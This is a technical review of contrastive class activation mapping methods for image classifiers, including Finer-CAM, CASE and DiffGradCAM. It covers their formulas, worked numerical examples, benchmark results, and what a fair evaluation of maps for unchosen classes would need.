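At the default setting, the body is still brighter than the wing, although much less so than before. The wing becomes brighter than the body when γ is about 0.76. Zhang and colleagues use γ to shift the map from the whole object to its distinctive details. In their tests, the measure they introduced for comparing two classes peaked when γ was 0.8.

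Finer-CAM subtracts the weights before the final ReLU. Subtracting two finished maps would lose any evidence against the grandala, because the ReLU has already set it to zero in the grandala's map. Zhang and colleagues tried subtracting finished maps and got noisy results, while Finer-CAM produced clean backgrounds.

The order matters much less when combining several foils. Averaging the three comparisons before or after the ReLU made almost no difference to their scores.

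### How well Finer-CAM works

For their main tests, Zhang and colleagues trained a linear classifier on top of the image encoder from CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. They used five datasets of similar-looking classes, two of birds and one each of cars, aircraft and fish.

A common masking test, the deletion test, removes pixels in order of their map values and averages the target's probability as they are removed, so lower scores are better. On Birds-525, a dataset of bird species, Grad-CAM scored 0.079 and Finer-CAM 0.076. Zhang and colleagues also report 0.080 for what appears to be the same version of Finer-CAM, so the difference between the two methods means little. They argue that the test is a poor fit for Finer-CAM because it measures only the target's probability and removes far more of the image than a few fine details.

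They therefore introduced the relative drop. It masks a small share of the pixels, usually 5%, and compares the fall in the target's probability with the fall in the probability of the most similar class:

$$\mathrm{RD} = (p_c - p_c^*) - (p_d - p_d^*)$$

The stars mark the probabilities after masking. Suppose the network assigns 0.70 to "grosbeak" and 0.20 to "grandala". Hiding part of the blue body lowers these to 0.40 and 0.10, because the probabilities of other blue birds rise. Hiding the wing changes both to 0.45. The grosbeak's probability falls more when the body is hidden, by 0.30 rather than 0.25, but the relative drop is larger for the wing, at 0.50 rather than 0.20.

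The relative drop is how much masking shrinks the gap between the two probabilities. This measure suits the question "why grosbeak rather than grandala?", but it also favours a method that looks for pixels responsible for that gap. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that using the second most probable class as the foil directly optimises the measure.

| Foil | Deletion (lower is better) | Relative drop (higher is better) |
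|---|---|---|
| None (Grad-CAM) | 0.079 | 0.174 |
| Second class | 0.079 | 0.198 |
| Third class | 0.080 | 0.178 |
| Fourth class | 0.081 | 0.174 |
| All three together | 0.076 | 0.192 |

The improvement is greatest when the foil is the class also used in the test, and it disappears when the foil is the fourth class. So the comparison picks out pixels that separate the two classes compared, but these pixels are not better in general.

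The effect is small but very consistent. On CUB-200, a dataset of 200 bird species, the relative drop rose from 0.101 to 0.112. Zhang and colleagues also applied their change to two methods related to Grad-CAM and repeated the tests with DINOv2, another pretrained image model. The relative drop at 5% improved in 29 of the 30 combinations of model, dataset and method.

A localisation test gives more independent support because it does not involve the foil. It measures the share of a map's total value that lies inside the box around the labelled object. On CUB-200, this share rose from 0.582 with Grad-CAM to 0.629 with Finer-CAM. On the car collection, it hardly changed, from 0.561 to 0.565.

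But the box surrounds the whole bird, so the test doesn't show whether the map highlights the wing. The improvement on CUB-200 probably comes partly from removing the background. Similar birds often live in similar places, and in one photograph Finer-CAM removed a beach that Grad-CAM had highlighted. If the beach counts towards both species, a contrastive map should leave it out.

*Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026), a review, cites the localisation results for CUB-200 and the cars in assessing Finer-CAM. It says explanations of fine-grained classes should often address "why this class rather than the closest alternative?" The argument about shared features supports this advice better than the localisation scores do, because the scores don't test whether a map found the distinguishing detail.

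Zhang and colleagues also show cases where Finer-CAM does not help. Grad-CAM sometimes highlights large areas outside the object, often when the classifier is wrong, and the contrast doesn't fix these maps. This is a serious limitation on CUB-200, where the CLIP-based classifier was right for only 58.4% of images. Finer-CAM may also produce nearly the ordinary map when no other class looks much like the target, as Contrast-CAM does with an unrelated foil.

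CLIP can score a picture against any text, so the target and the foil can both be descriptions instead of fixed classes. When Zhang and colleagues used "red epaulets", the patches on a bird's shoulders, as the target, Grad-CAM responded only weakly. Finer-CAM located the red patches by using "bird" as the foil.

They suggest using such maps to check what a classifier has learned. For two similar species in CUB-200, they picked the three labelled traits that differed most, mapped each with CLIP, and compared these maps with the classifier's contrastive map. In one example, the classifier relied mainly on the bird's crest. If the maps disagree, the classifier may be using something else, such as the background, or the list of traits may be incomplete.

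### Removing the shared direction

*CASE* takes a different approach to the amount of subtraction. Instead of a fixed γ, it removes as much of the foils' gradient as the target's gradient contains. It first uses held-out images to find the three classes that the network most often confuses with the target, and averages their gradients. If *g* is the target's gradient and $\bar g$ is this average, the method keeps

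$$g^{\perp} = g - \frac{g\cdot\bar g}{\|\bar g\|^2}\,\bar g$$

The result is at right angles to $\bar g$. It then weights the feature maps with $g^{\perp}$ and applies a ReLU.

In the bird example, the weights on the two features were (5, 1) for "grosbeak" and (5, −1) for "grandala". With the grandala as the only foil, the fraction is 24/26, or 0.92, and subtracting that fraction of the grandala weights from the grosbeak weights leaves (0.38, 1.92). The map's value is then about 1.5 on the body and 4.2 on the wing. Finer-CAM would give the same map with γ set to 0.92.

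The projection can also produce wrong attributions, because it removes the foil's direction even where the two classes' weights have opposite signs. Suppose the weights on stripes and trunk are (3, −1) for "zebra" and (−1, 3) for "elephant". The logit difference has weights of (4, −4), which correctly count the trunk against "zebra". The fraction in the formula is −0.6, so the method adds part of the elephant's gradient instead of subtracting it. The resulting weights are (2.4, 0.8), which count the trunk as evidence for "zebra". This is probably rare among classes that a network often confuses, since their gradients should usually point in similar directions, but it makes the method unsuitable for an arbitrary foil.

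A confusion-based list also gives every image of a class the same foils. If a network often confuses zebras with horses, "horse" will be on the list even for a zebra photograph in which the only other high-scoring class is "elephant".

Of the six methods tested for overlap between their maps for the two most probable classes, only this one passed on all four networks. It also passed at the DenseNet-201 layer where ordinary Grad-CAM failed. These results are weaker evidence than they seem, because the method removes what similar classes share, and maps pass the test when they overlap little.

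A masking test is more informative. The table shows the average fall in the predicted class's probability after hiding the top 5% of pixels.

| Network | Grad-CAM | CASE |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 0.192 | 0.205 |
| DenseNet-201 | 0.113 | 0.116 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.136 | 0.141 |
| VGG-19 | 0.133 | 0.132 |

None of these differences is statistically significant. On VGG-19, two other relatives of Grad-CAM, LayerCAM and Score-CAM, did significantly better than CASE, with falls of 0.154 and 0.147. *CASE* explains that the features that distinguish a class may matter less to its probability than strong features that several classes share. That is reasonable, but it means the test can't show whether the maps found the distinguishing features. A test of the gap between the two classes, like the relative drop, would have been more relevant.

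The projection could also leave nothing if the target and its foils had the same gradient. *CASE* checked 4,774 maps and found none where the remaining gradient was less than a ten-thousandth as long as the original. This rules out empty maps, but a gradient with 1% of its original length left would also have passed, and what remained could be mostly noise. Using one, five or ten foils instead of three made little difference.

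### DiffGradCAM and manipulated networks

Piland and colleagues designed DiffGradCAM to resist attempts to make a network's maps misleading. Its three versions each take about 50 milliseconds per map, as does Grad-CAM.

In their test, the fine-tuning took one pass through the training data and rewarded networks for highlighting the border of the image. The border covered 28 of the 49 cells in DenseNet-121's maps. The average version changed little on three of the four networks, by 0.040 to 0.057 in mean squared error. The next table gives the same measure for the strongest-rival and weighted-contrast versions. It also includes Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM that uses higher-order derivatives to weight each cell separately.

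| Network | Grad-CAM | Strongest rival | Weighted | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 0.102 | 0.120 | 0.105 | 0.030 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.232 | 0.091 | 0.080 | 0.063 |
| Inception-v3 | 0.255 | 0.124 | 0.113 | 0.035 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 0.111 | 0.086 | 0.081 | 0.148 |

The versions that compare the target with its most likely rivals resisted manipulation less well than the average version on the first three networks, and did no better than Grad-CAM on DenseNet-121. One possible reason is that fine-tuning changes which class comes second. The map would then change because it compares the target with a different class, even if nobody has manipulated the explanation itself.

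Grad-CAM++, which does not compare classes, was more stable than the average version on two networks, so stability in this test is not unique to contrastive methods. Users also face a trade-off, because the average version is usually the most stable of the three but hardly differs from Grad-CAM on ordinary networks.

In *Divisive Decisions* (Piland, Sweet and Czajka, 2025), the same group used difference maps in training. They rewarded two-class networks when the correct class's map minus the other class's map matched regions that people had marked as important. Compared with training on the correct class's map alone, this raised the score for detecting synthetic faces from 0.602 to 0.651 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), but lowered the score for chest X-rays from 0.866 to 0.857.

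### Vision transformers

Grad-CAM relies on the fact that in a convolutional network, each cell of a late feature map mainly represents the matching part of the image. A cell in the upper left, for example, mainly represents the upper left of the image. Vision transformers don't guarantee this. They cut the image into patches and represent each patch by a list of numbers, called a token. In every layer, an attention step lets each token take in information from any other. By a late layer, a token may contain little information about the patch it started from.

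Eriksson and colleagues tested the weighted contrast on a vision transformer they had fine-tuned on food photographs. They treated the output of a late attention step as a set of feature maps and applied Grad-CAM without its ReLU. Most of the resulting maps had no apparent relation to the image. The few good ones came from different layers for different images, so a user would not know in advance which layer to trust. Subtracting the other classes cannot recover spatial information that the network has already mixed across positions.

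Gradient-weighted attention rollout worked better. Each attention step has a matrix that records how much information each token takes from every other token. The method multiplies each entry by its gradient, averages over the parallel attention units in the layer, and then multiplies the matrices of all the layers together to trace the information back to the image patches. For a dish that the network classified as both pad thai and rice, the maps highlighted the noodles for the first class and the rice for the second. The contrast made the maps more detailed. For a picture with one dominant class and many rivals at around 5%, the contrastive map looked much like the ordinary one, as expected when the rivals' evidence cancels out.

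These are only a few pictures, and the mathematics is less simple than for Grad-CAM because attention rollout multiplies gradients from different layers, so it is not linear in the starting vector. Suppose one path through two layers has gradients of 3 and 3 for class A and 2 and 2 for class B. The path scores 9 for A and 4 for B, a difference of 5. Starting from the logit difference instead gives gradients of 1 and 1, and a score of 1. Wang and Wang's proof that explaining the probability gives the weighted contrast therefore does not apply to attention rollout.

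*CASE* leaves out transformers because, it says, they need other attribution methods. But the Finer-CAM tests used CLIP and DINOv2, which are vision transformers, and Zhang and colleagues obtained recognisable maps from both. The two groups used differently trained networks, different pictures and different adaptations of Grad-CAM, so it is hard to tell which of these accounts for the difference. The localisation scores do not show which either, because even a uniform map scores as high as the share of the picture that the box covers. It makes sense to check that a transformer's ordinary Grad-CAM map locates the object before making a contrastive one.

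## Does the contrast repair the map for an unchosen class?

If a network labels a photograph "zebra", an ordinary map for "elephant" may be nearly a copy of the zebra map. Whether a contrast fixes this depends on how close the network came to choosing "elephant". When the unchosen class is a strong rival, contrastive maps show the evidence for it much better than ordinary maps do. Researchers have hardly tested classes that are far behind but, based on the mathematics, a contrastive map for one of these will probably show mostly the zebra again, with the signs reversed.

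### The second most probable class

Iwana and colleagues checked this by running their masking test on VGG16 with the second most probable class as the target. They covered the highest point on each map and measured how that class's probability changed.

Softmax-gradient LRP, which subtracts most heavily for the most likely rival classes, did best at every patch size from 1 to 9 pixels. Guided Grad-CAM did worse than contrastive LRP at every size. But when the target was the correct label, Guided Grad-CAM slightly beat even softmax-gradient LRP on large patches. Iwana and colleagues conclude that Guided Grad-CAM mainly finds the most conspicuous class.

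Covering either the point that plain LRP rated highest or a random point raised the second class's probability, probably because these points lay on the main object. Suppose the logits for "zebra" and "elephant" are 12 and 10, so that "elephant" has a probability of 0.12. If covering part of the zebra lowers the "zebra" logit to 11 and leaves the other unchanged, the probability of "elephant" rises to 0.27. Plain LRP's map for the second class often highlighted evidence for the first, and the contrast corrected this.

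The result mainly reflects images for which the network gives two classes a substantial probability. A class with a probability of 0.001 can lose at most 0.001, so it adds almost nothing to the average drop in probability.

### Keeping only the evidence for one bird

Eriksson and colleagues repeated an experiment by Wang and Wang on the bird photographs in CUB-200. They used a fine-tuned VGG16 and only images where the second most probable class had a probability above 0.1. For each of the top two classes, they made an ordinary map and a weighted contrastive map. They kept the parts of the image where the map had positive values and blurred the rest, changing the same number of pixels for both kinds of map.

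They measured each class's relative probability, which ignores all but the top two classes:

$$\bar p_t = \frac{e^{z_t}}{e^{z_1}+e^{z_2}}$$

The table shows averages for three ways of making the maps. Linear Approximation multiplies each cell of a feature map by its own gradient. XGrad-CAM is a variant of Grad-CAM that gives more weight to gradients at strongly active cells.

| Method | Class | Original image | Ordinary map | Contrastive map |
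|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | predicted | 0.712 | 0.747 | 0.858 |
| Grad-CAM | second | 0.288 | 0.461 | 0.759 |
| Linear Approximation | predicted | 0.712 | 0.695 | 0.789 |
| Linear Approximation | second | 0.288 | 0.560 | 0.738 |
| XGrad-CAM | predicted | 0.712 | 0.733 | 0.847 |
| XGrad-CAM | second | 0.288 | 0.504 | 0.785 |

The contrast helped both classes, but the second far more. After the blurring, the second species still trailed the first with ordinary Grad-CAM but was well ahead of it with contrastive Grad-CAM.

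The ordinary map may have contributed little to the rise from 0.288 to 0.461. Blurring removes information the network uses to distinguish the two species, so the relative probability should drift towards 0.5 whichever part of the picture is blurred. The experiment had no random mask to measure this drift. However, drift towards 0.5 can't explain the value of 0.759, which is well above 0.5.

When Eriksson and colleagues kept only the negative parts of the ordinary Grad-CAM map for the predicted species, that species fell to 0.428, which means the second species rose to 0.572. With its own ordinary map, the second species reached only 0.461. Reversing the map for the first species would therefore have been a better way to find evidence for the second.

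The two species' contrastive maps were nearly negatives of each other because each species was the other's main rival. Keeping only the negative parts of the predicted species' map gave a score of 0.729 for the second species, close to the 0.759 from its own contrastive map. The contrast therefore repaired the second species' map, but the repaired map added little to the predicted species' contrastive map.

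*Back to the Baseline* (2025) argues, both in theory and with examples, that the choice of replacement pixels can strongly affect how methods rank in tests that remove or restore parts of an image. In the bird experiment, however, the choice hardly mattered. With black instead of blur, the second species reached 0.469 with ordinary Grad-CAM and 0.761 with the contrastive version, and with average colours it reached 0.468 and 0.759.

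The test covers only pairs of bird species that are possible labels for the same photograph. It doesn't measure how well the method separates two objects in one scene, such as an elephant and a zebra standing beside it, though the second-class test on ImageNet included scenes with several objects.

### When one class dominates

Eriksson and colleagues also ran the Grad-CAM experiment on the images they had first excluded, where the second class had a probability below 0.1. On these images, the relative probability of the predicted class started at 0.985. Keeping the positive parts changed it to 0.981 with the ordinary map and 0.979 with the contrastive map.

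These figures can't show much, because a score of 0.985 has almost no room to rise. The negative parts are more informative. Keeping only those parts lowered the predicted class's score to 0.442 with the ordinary map and 0.351 with the contrastive map, so the contrast still helped find evidence against the prediction.

They left the second class out of the results because its probability averaged only 0.01 and they considered it mostly ambiguous. Wang and Wang did not test images with a dominant class, so neither experiment shows whether a contrast repairs the map for a class that is much less probable than the top one.

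This gap matters most when the network is highly confident in the wrong answer. In an example from Cai, ResNet-18 labelled a tiger shark "hammerhead", and the map for "hammerhead" marked the shark's tail instead of its whole body. The map suggests what led to the wrong label, but not why "tiger shark" scored lower.

Standard tests rarely cover maps for an unchosen class. Cai notes that earlier studies usually explained the true label or used only correctly classified images. Cai explains the predicted label instead. The true label is an unchosen class whenever the network is wrong, but an average over all images hides those cases. The faithfulness criteria that *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) compares also use the score of the predicted class.

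### What a distant class's map should show

If the network is almost certain of "zebra" and a user selects "lion" as the target, the weighted contrast nearly equals the explanation of "zebra rather than lion" with the signs reversed.

The zebra map will usually dominate this difference. Suppose it is 3.5 times as strong as the others, in line with Eriksson and colleagues' estimate for dominant classes, and that the maps for "zebra", "lion" and "teapot" are unrelated, so that they are at right angles to each other. Writing these maps as $\phi_Z$, $\phi_L$ and $\phi_T$, the cosine similarities are

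$$\cos(\phi_L-\phi_Z,\,-\phi_Z)=\frac{3.5}{\sqrt{1+3.5^2}}\approx 0.96$$

$$\cos(\phi_L-\phi_Z,\,\phi_T-\phi_Z)=\frac{3.5^2}{1+3.5^2}\approx 0.92$$

The contrastive maps for "lion" and "teapot" are therefore both almost the reversed zebra map. Their similarity is 0.92, while the ordinary maps for the two classes had a similarity of zero. Subtraction makes the map for each unchosen class less like the map for the chosen class, but more like the maps for other unchosen classes. Real maps are not exactly at right angles, but the prediction fits the experiments with Contrast-CAM, where most foils gave nearly the same map.

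A reversed zebra map may well show the main reason the network did not choose "lion", which is that it found a zebra. But the user could have learned that from the zebra map. If the software hides negative values, the reversed zebra disappears, and the user sees only the faint areas that count more for "lion" than for "zebra", perhaps brightened to use the display's full range.

The contrast is also still a local measurement, describing how small changes to this photograph would affect the gap between two logits. Closing that gap may not make the network predict the target class. Suppose the logits are 14 for "zebra", 9 for "horse" and 3 for "lion", and hiding the stripes lowers only "zebra", to 4. The gap between "zebra" and "lion" shrinks from 11 to 1, but the network now predicts "horse" and gives "lion" a probability of about 0.25%.

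Perturbation methods have the same problem as gradients if they measure probabilities. In this example, hiding the stripes makes "lion" about 150 times as probable, although its logit doesn't change. An occlusion map for the probability of "lion" would therefore mark the stripes as strong evidence against it, while a map for the "lion" logit would leave them blank.

### Recent tests of unchosen classes

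The tests from 2025 and 2026 that include an unchosen class mostly use a close rival, or measure only whether two maps differ.

*CASE* compared the maps for the two most probable classes, and two of its methods work partly by perturbation. Ablation-CAM switches off one feature map at a time and weights it by the resulting fall in the class score. It passed the overlap test on only one of the four networks. Score-CAM uses each feature map as a mask on the image and weights it by the masked image's score. It passed on three networks. Perturbation alone evidently does not guarantee that a map responds to the class. Even passing may mean little, because some of the Score-CAM maps were almost empty, and a nearly empty map can't overlap much with another.

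*Rethinking Saliency Maps* tested ten methods on four networks, including contrastive versions of Grad-CAM and SHAP. The foil was always the second-highest class from the same group, such as another kind of car. On ImageNet images with ResNet-50, contrastive Grad-CAM scored 22.64 and contrastive SHAP 15.91 for comparisons between two classes (higher is better). But every method in this test was adapted to the contrastive question, so the scores do not show what the contrast added.

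The score would not work well for distant classes either. It is based on the difference between two probabilities, so if the foil's probability stays near zero, the difference is nearly equal to the other class's probability. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* criticises an earlier score for a related reason. That score multiplies probabilities, so it penalises a good map when the foil's probability was low from the start.

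Jo, Jang and Park (2026), in *Decision-Aware Attention Propagation for Vision Transformer Explainability*, measured class sensitivity in vision transformers by comparing the map for the predicted class with the map for its strongest rival, using 800 ImageNet images per setting. A score of 0 meant that the image patches had the same ranking in both maps. Ordinary attention rollout scored 0.000 on every network because it combines attention matrices without using any class's score. Their method, which uses a Grad-CAM map to guide the rollout, scored between 0.25 and 0.39.

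Higher class sensitivity did not mean a better map. On the smallest network, their method had the highest class sensitivity (0.386) of the five they compared, but the worst results in three masking tests. For example, when they kept only the top tenth of the patches, the predicted class retained 11.7% of its probability, compared with 23.8% for the best method.

Some tests do use very different classes. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, describes tests that compare the map for the most likely class with the map for the least likely class or a random one. Lower similarity is better in these tests. A contrastive map for a distant class should do well on them, because reversing the zebra map makes it as different from the original as possible.

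### A test with two unchosen classes

The most useful test for distant classes uses computer-generated birds. *FunnyBirds* (2023) introduced a dataset of 50 invented species, each with a beak, wings, feet, eyes and a tail. The software can label the pixels that belong to each part and remove any part from the scene.

*ConEx* (2026) gives the formula for the dataset's target-sensitivity test. For each image, the test picks two other species that each share exactly two parts with the bird shown. Suppose species A shares the bird's beak and wings, and species B shares its feet and tail. The map for A should give the beak and wings more relevance than the map for B does, and the map for B should give more to the feet and tail. Each correct comparison earns half a point. Both species should be unchosen classes, since neither matches the bird in the image. The score doesn't use any probabilities.

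This test reveals a limit of the contrast. In the usual protocol, as *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) describes it, a part's importance is the sum of the attributions inside its outline, which the protocol enlarges slightly. Let *P* be the total for the beak and wings, and let *Z* be the species that the network predicts. Then

$$P(\phi_A-\phi_Z) > P(\phi_B-\phi_Z)\quad\text{exactly when}\quad P(\phi_A) > P(\phi_B)$$

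For a linear method that keeps its signs and scale, contrasting two unchosen classes with the predicted class subtracts the same map from both, which leaves the difference between them unchanged. The contrast must therefore get the same score as the ordinary maps, so it can't help to tell the two classes apart.

For a direct contrast between A and B, the two comparisons in the test only check whether the map for "A rather than B" is positive on the beak and wings and negative on the feet and tail. So if a photograph is labelled "zebra" and a user wants to know what supports "elephant" in particular, they may learn more by choosing another unchosen class, such as "lion", as the foil.

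The test assumes that the network uses the bird parts as intended, and it checks only which map gives a part more relevance, not whether the amounts are right. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* applied the wider FunnyBirds protocol, including its tests of contrast, to several versions of integrated gradients, which explain single classes, on ResNet-50, VGG16 and a vision transformer. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared ordinary and contrastive maps for distant classes and checked which were correct.

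### When the score favours the method

Eriksson and colleagues object that all of Wang and Wang's measurements use class probabilities, so maps computed from those probabilities have an obvious advantage. The example in the table shows how large this advantage can be. It lists what four parts of a photograph contribute to each logit, assuming for simplicity that a blurred part contributes nothing.

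| | Elephant | Zebra | Elephant minus zebra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra's body | 2 | 6 | −4 |
| Elephant's head | 3 | −1 | 4 |
| Grass | −1 | 1 | −2 |
| Sky | −0.5 | −2 | 1.5 |
| Total | 3.5 | 4 | −0.5 |

The ordinary map for "elephant" is positive on the zebra's body and the elephant's head. Keeping only those parts gives both classes a logit of 5, so the relative probability of "elephant" is 0.5. The contrastive map is positive on the elephant's head and the sky. Keeping only those parts gives "elephant" a logit of 2.5 and "zebra" a logit of −3, which raises the relative probability of "elephant" to 0.996.

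By this measure, the contrastive map is far better. But if we score the maps by the "elephant" logit instead, the ordinary map does better, 5 to 2.5, so each map does best on the quantity it explains.

The bird experiment still has some value. Its score matches the question "why this species rather than that one?", and the contrastive maps could have failed, because blurring a large part of an image is a far bigger change than the small ones a gradient describes. Their success shows that they predicted the effects of a large change quite well, but not that they explain a single class's logit better.

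The second-class masking test is partly circular too, because softmax-gradient LRP starts from the gradient of the probability that the test measures. But circularity can't explain the whole result, because contrastive LRP also beat Guided Grad-CAM without starting from that gradient.

Scoring by logits would not solve the problem. It would favour ordinary maps. Srinivas and Fleuret also show that logit scoring tests the network's implicit model of images rather than how the network chooses between classes.

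Perturbation methods can have the same advantage. KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values by hiding many combinations of regions and recording the output. In *Decomposition of Evidence, Contradiction, and Fragility in Perturbation Responses* (2026), it did best on a benchmark scored with the same kind of deletions. It did less well on FunnyBirds when the test altered the images in ways the methods had not used to compute their maps.

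### What a fair test needs

A fair test of the map for an unchosen class would need to:

- cover classes at several distances, from the runner-up to classes with almost no probability, and report them separately
- include pictures with several objects, as well as targets that are absent from the picture
- report the change in each logit as well as the gap between them
- alter the image in ways that the methods did not use, with several kinds of replacement pixels and a random mask for comparison
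- compare all methods at the same layer
- include the reversed ordinary map for the predicted class as a control

Comparison with the reversed map matters most for distant classes. If a map for "lion rather than zebra" does no better than the zebra map with its signs flipped, the contrast shows nothing specific to lions. The bird experiment allows a rough version of this check for close rivals, and the contrastive map did clearly better there, 0.759 to 0.572.

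The problem can go unnoticed without images that contain several objects. Sixt and colleagues suggest that researchers overlooked it partly because most images in standard datasets contain only one class of object.

Rao and colleagues built DiFull, a test with known answers, from real photographs. They arrange four photographs in a grid and pass each one through the network separately, so each has its own classifier, which receives nothing from the other three. If a map for one photograph's class marks a different photograph, the map must be wrong.

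They also put two photographs of the same class in opposite corners. A method that marks anything resembling the target will highlight both, although only one can affect the score. An ordinary grid can't show whether highlighting two similar images is a mistake. In a grid with two breeds of dog, for example, each dog's features influenced the score for the other breed, so a map that marked both might have been correct.

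The same design would work for contrasts, but with a different correct answer. If one photograph shows an elephant and another a zebra, both affect the difference between the two scores. A map for "elephant rather than zebra" should therefore be able to mark both, and should leave the other two photographs blank.

Rao and colleagues also found that comparing methods at different layers can be misleading. Grad-CAM usually explains only the last part of a network, while many gradient methods explain all of it, which is a harder task. When they applied the methods at the same layers, some of the apparent differences nearly disappeared.

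### Which causes does subtraction remove?

Maps for different classes can look alike for several reasons, and subtraction deals with only some of them.

| Cause | Does subtraction remove it? |
|---|---|
| Similar last-layer weights | Yes, if the foil is the class with similar weights |
| A function added to every logit | Yes with linear methods, but not with the z+ rule |
| Shared active units | Only where they contribute equally to both classes |
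| Convergence under the z+ rule | No, although some useful information may remain |
| Negative terms removed during the backward pass | Only partly |
| Detectors that are switched off | No |

Subtraction helps most when the two classes have similar last-layer weights. *SCOUT* (2020) found that maps of the difference between two classes did better than single-class maps for both simulated beginners and simulated advanced users. The gain was larger for the advanced users, whose alternative classes were more like the predicted one. Their single-class maps overlapped most, so there was more for the contrast to remove. For a class unlike the predicted one, the last-layer weights are usually different already.

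If the attribution method is linear, a function added to every logit cancels exactly in the contrast between two classes. In *How to Probe*, Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025) built two final layers whose logits differed by such a function, so their predictions were always the same. They then used LRP to explain the class "bighorn" in a grid of photographs. With one layer, 65.7% of the positive relevance fell on the correct photograph, and with the other only 11.9%. A gradient map of the difference between two logits would be the same for both layers.

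Like Oh and Noh, they tried training the final layer with a separate yes-or-no loss for each class. Maps from a wide range of methods, including perturbation methods such as LIME, then located their target classes better.

Shared active units sometimes belong on the map. If grass contributes 3 to "zebra" and 2 to "elephant", the remaining 1 is a real difference and should stay.

Subtraction does not prevent convergence under the z+ rule. Sixt and colleagues point out that gradient and perturbation methods avoid this problem because they do not use modified backward-pass rules.

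Guided backpropagation has a similar problem because it removes negative terms. A contrastive starting vector changes the signal at the top of the network, but every ReLU below it deletes the negative values again and makes the map look more like the input image. Subtracting one finished map from another leaves only the small differences that the ReLUs did not remove. The contrast did help DeconvNet in the pointing game, so these deletions don't always cancel its effect completely.

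Subtraction does not help with inactive detectors. This is most likely to matter for distant classes, which often score low because the network has not detected their distinctive features.

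## What happens to missing and shared evidence?

A difference map can leave out evidence that a user wants to see. A feature that supports "beagle" and "English foxhound" equally cancels out, so it looks the same as a feature that affects neither class. And if a bird isn't a cardinal because it has no crest, the photograph has no crest pixels to mark, so a map can at best mark where the crest would be.

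### Showing both halves of a score

Because of linearity, a simple remedy for shared evidence is to show the two halves of the difference as well as the total. *Contrastive Concept Importance* (Visser, Roberts and Hammer) does this for concepts, which are visual patterns that recur across many images of a class.

They collect the activations of a late layer of ResNet-50 for many images of the target class, and put them in a matrix *A* with one row per image. Non-negative matrix factorisation then approximates *A* as a product of two smaller matrices that contain no negative numbers:

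$$A \approx U W^{\top}$$

Each of the ten columns of *W* is a concept, a group of units that tend to be active together. Each row of *U* gives the amount of each concept in one image. For a new image, software searches for the mixture of concepts that best reproduces the image's activations. Integrated gradients then attributes the logit difference to the concepts, starting from a baseline with no concepts.

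The score of concept *i* is $P_i + Q_i$, where $P_i is the amount the concept adds to the target's logit and $Q_i$ is the amount it takes away from the foil's. The table gives invented numbers for "beagle rather than foxhound".

| Concept | *P* (effect on "beagle") | *Q* (minus the effect on "foxhound") | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hound's ears | 6 | −6 | 0 |
| Grass | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Short legs | 2 | 1 | 3 |

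The ears and the grass have the same total, but the two parts show that the ears matter to both classes and the grass matters to neither.

ResNet-50 often confuses beagles with English foxhounds. For this pair, several of the strongest concepts raised both logits, so their effects partly cancelled in the comparison. One concept that ranked high for "beagle" in general mattered much less for the choice between the two dogs. Another favoured "foxhound", although an ordinary ranking would list it only as important for "beagle".

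The network confuses beagles with Rhodesian ridgebacks less often. With ridgebacks as the foil, more concepts raised the "beagle" logit while barely changing the "Rhodesian ridgeback" logit or slightly lowering it. The network has more evidence that separates these two breeds, which may be why it makes fewer mistakes.

To test the rankings, Visser and colleagues removed the two highest-ranked concepts from the activations and measured how far the logit difference moved in the expected direction. Over 202 pairs of classes, it moved further with the contrastive ranking than with a random one. The gain over ordinary importance was clearest for concepts that support the foil, which is unsurprising because an ordinary ranking for "beagle" isn't designed to put evidence for foxhounds first. Because the test uses the same logit difference that the method attributes, it shows that the rankings are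 accurate, but not that they help anyone understand the network.

Ten concepts can't reproduce the activations exactly, so the scores explain logits that differ slightly from the real ones. Visser and colleagues therefore advise caution about the size of the scores. The ranking and signs of the scores were more reliable, including when the researchers removed concepts from the original activations instead of the approximation.

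Splitting the score also brings back an ambiguity. Adding the same function to every logit changes *P* and *Q* by opposite amounts, so a network could appear to have a lot of shared evidence that affects no probability. A hound's ears are real evidence for both dogs only because they make both more probable than a class like "teapot". Subtracting the average logit of all classes from each of the two logits before splitting would remove the ambiguity.

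The ten concepts come from images of the target class, so they may also exclude a pattern that only foxhounds have, in which case that pattern gets no score.

### Evidence that is not in the picture

*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) describes the same gap in medical imaging, where explanations that mask parts of a scan to locate a tumour are less useful when the network has found none.

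A missing feature can matter simply because nothing in the picture raises the foil's logit. But a network can also treat an absence as positive evidence for another class. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, say that a unit encodes the absence of a pattern if adding the pattern to the image lowers the unit's output. Suppose a unit that supports "sparrow" computes

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(f - 2c)$$

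where *f* is the strength of brown plumage and *c* the strength of a crest. For a brown bird without a crest, *f* is 5 and *c* is 0, so the output is 5. A crest with a strength of 2 would reduce it to 1. Gradient times input gives all 5 to the plumage, which is correct, but the map doesn't show that a crest would have removed most of this evidence.

Such units seem to be common. For each channel in VGG19's last layer before the classifier, Hesse and colleagues took the 100 images that activated it most and pasted a small patch into a random corner of each. The average activation was 2.98 without a patch and 2.68 with a random patch. It fell to 0.94 with patches selected for activating the channel least. On ResNet-50, the three values were 0.18, 0.16 and 0.03. In several examples, a channel responded to one breed of dog and features of a similar breed suppressed it. For instance, Leonberger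 features suppressed a border collie channel.

To remedy this, they compute the map for an unchosen class on images of other classes and keep its signs. The suppressing pattern is present in these images and receives a negative value.

They applied this to photographs of skin lesions. In the training set, every benign lesion had a coloured patch beside it and no malignant one did, so a network could learn the patch instead of the disease. A common countermeasure penalises any attribution to the patch in the map for the correct class. For benign images, Hesse and colleagues also penalised it in the map for "malignant". The table shows average accuracy on new images.

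| Training | No patches | Patches only beside malignant lesions |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.51 | 0.02 |
| Penalty on the correct class's map | 0.77 | 0.41 |
| Penalty on both maps | 0.81 | 0.59 |

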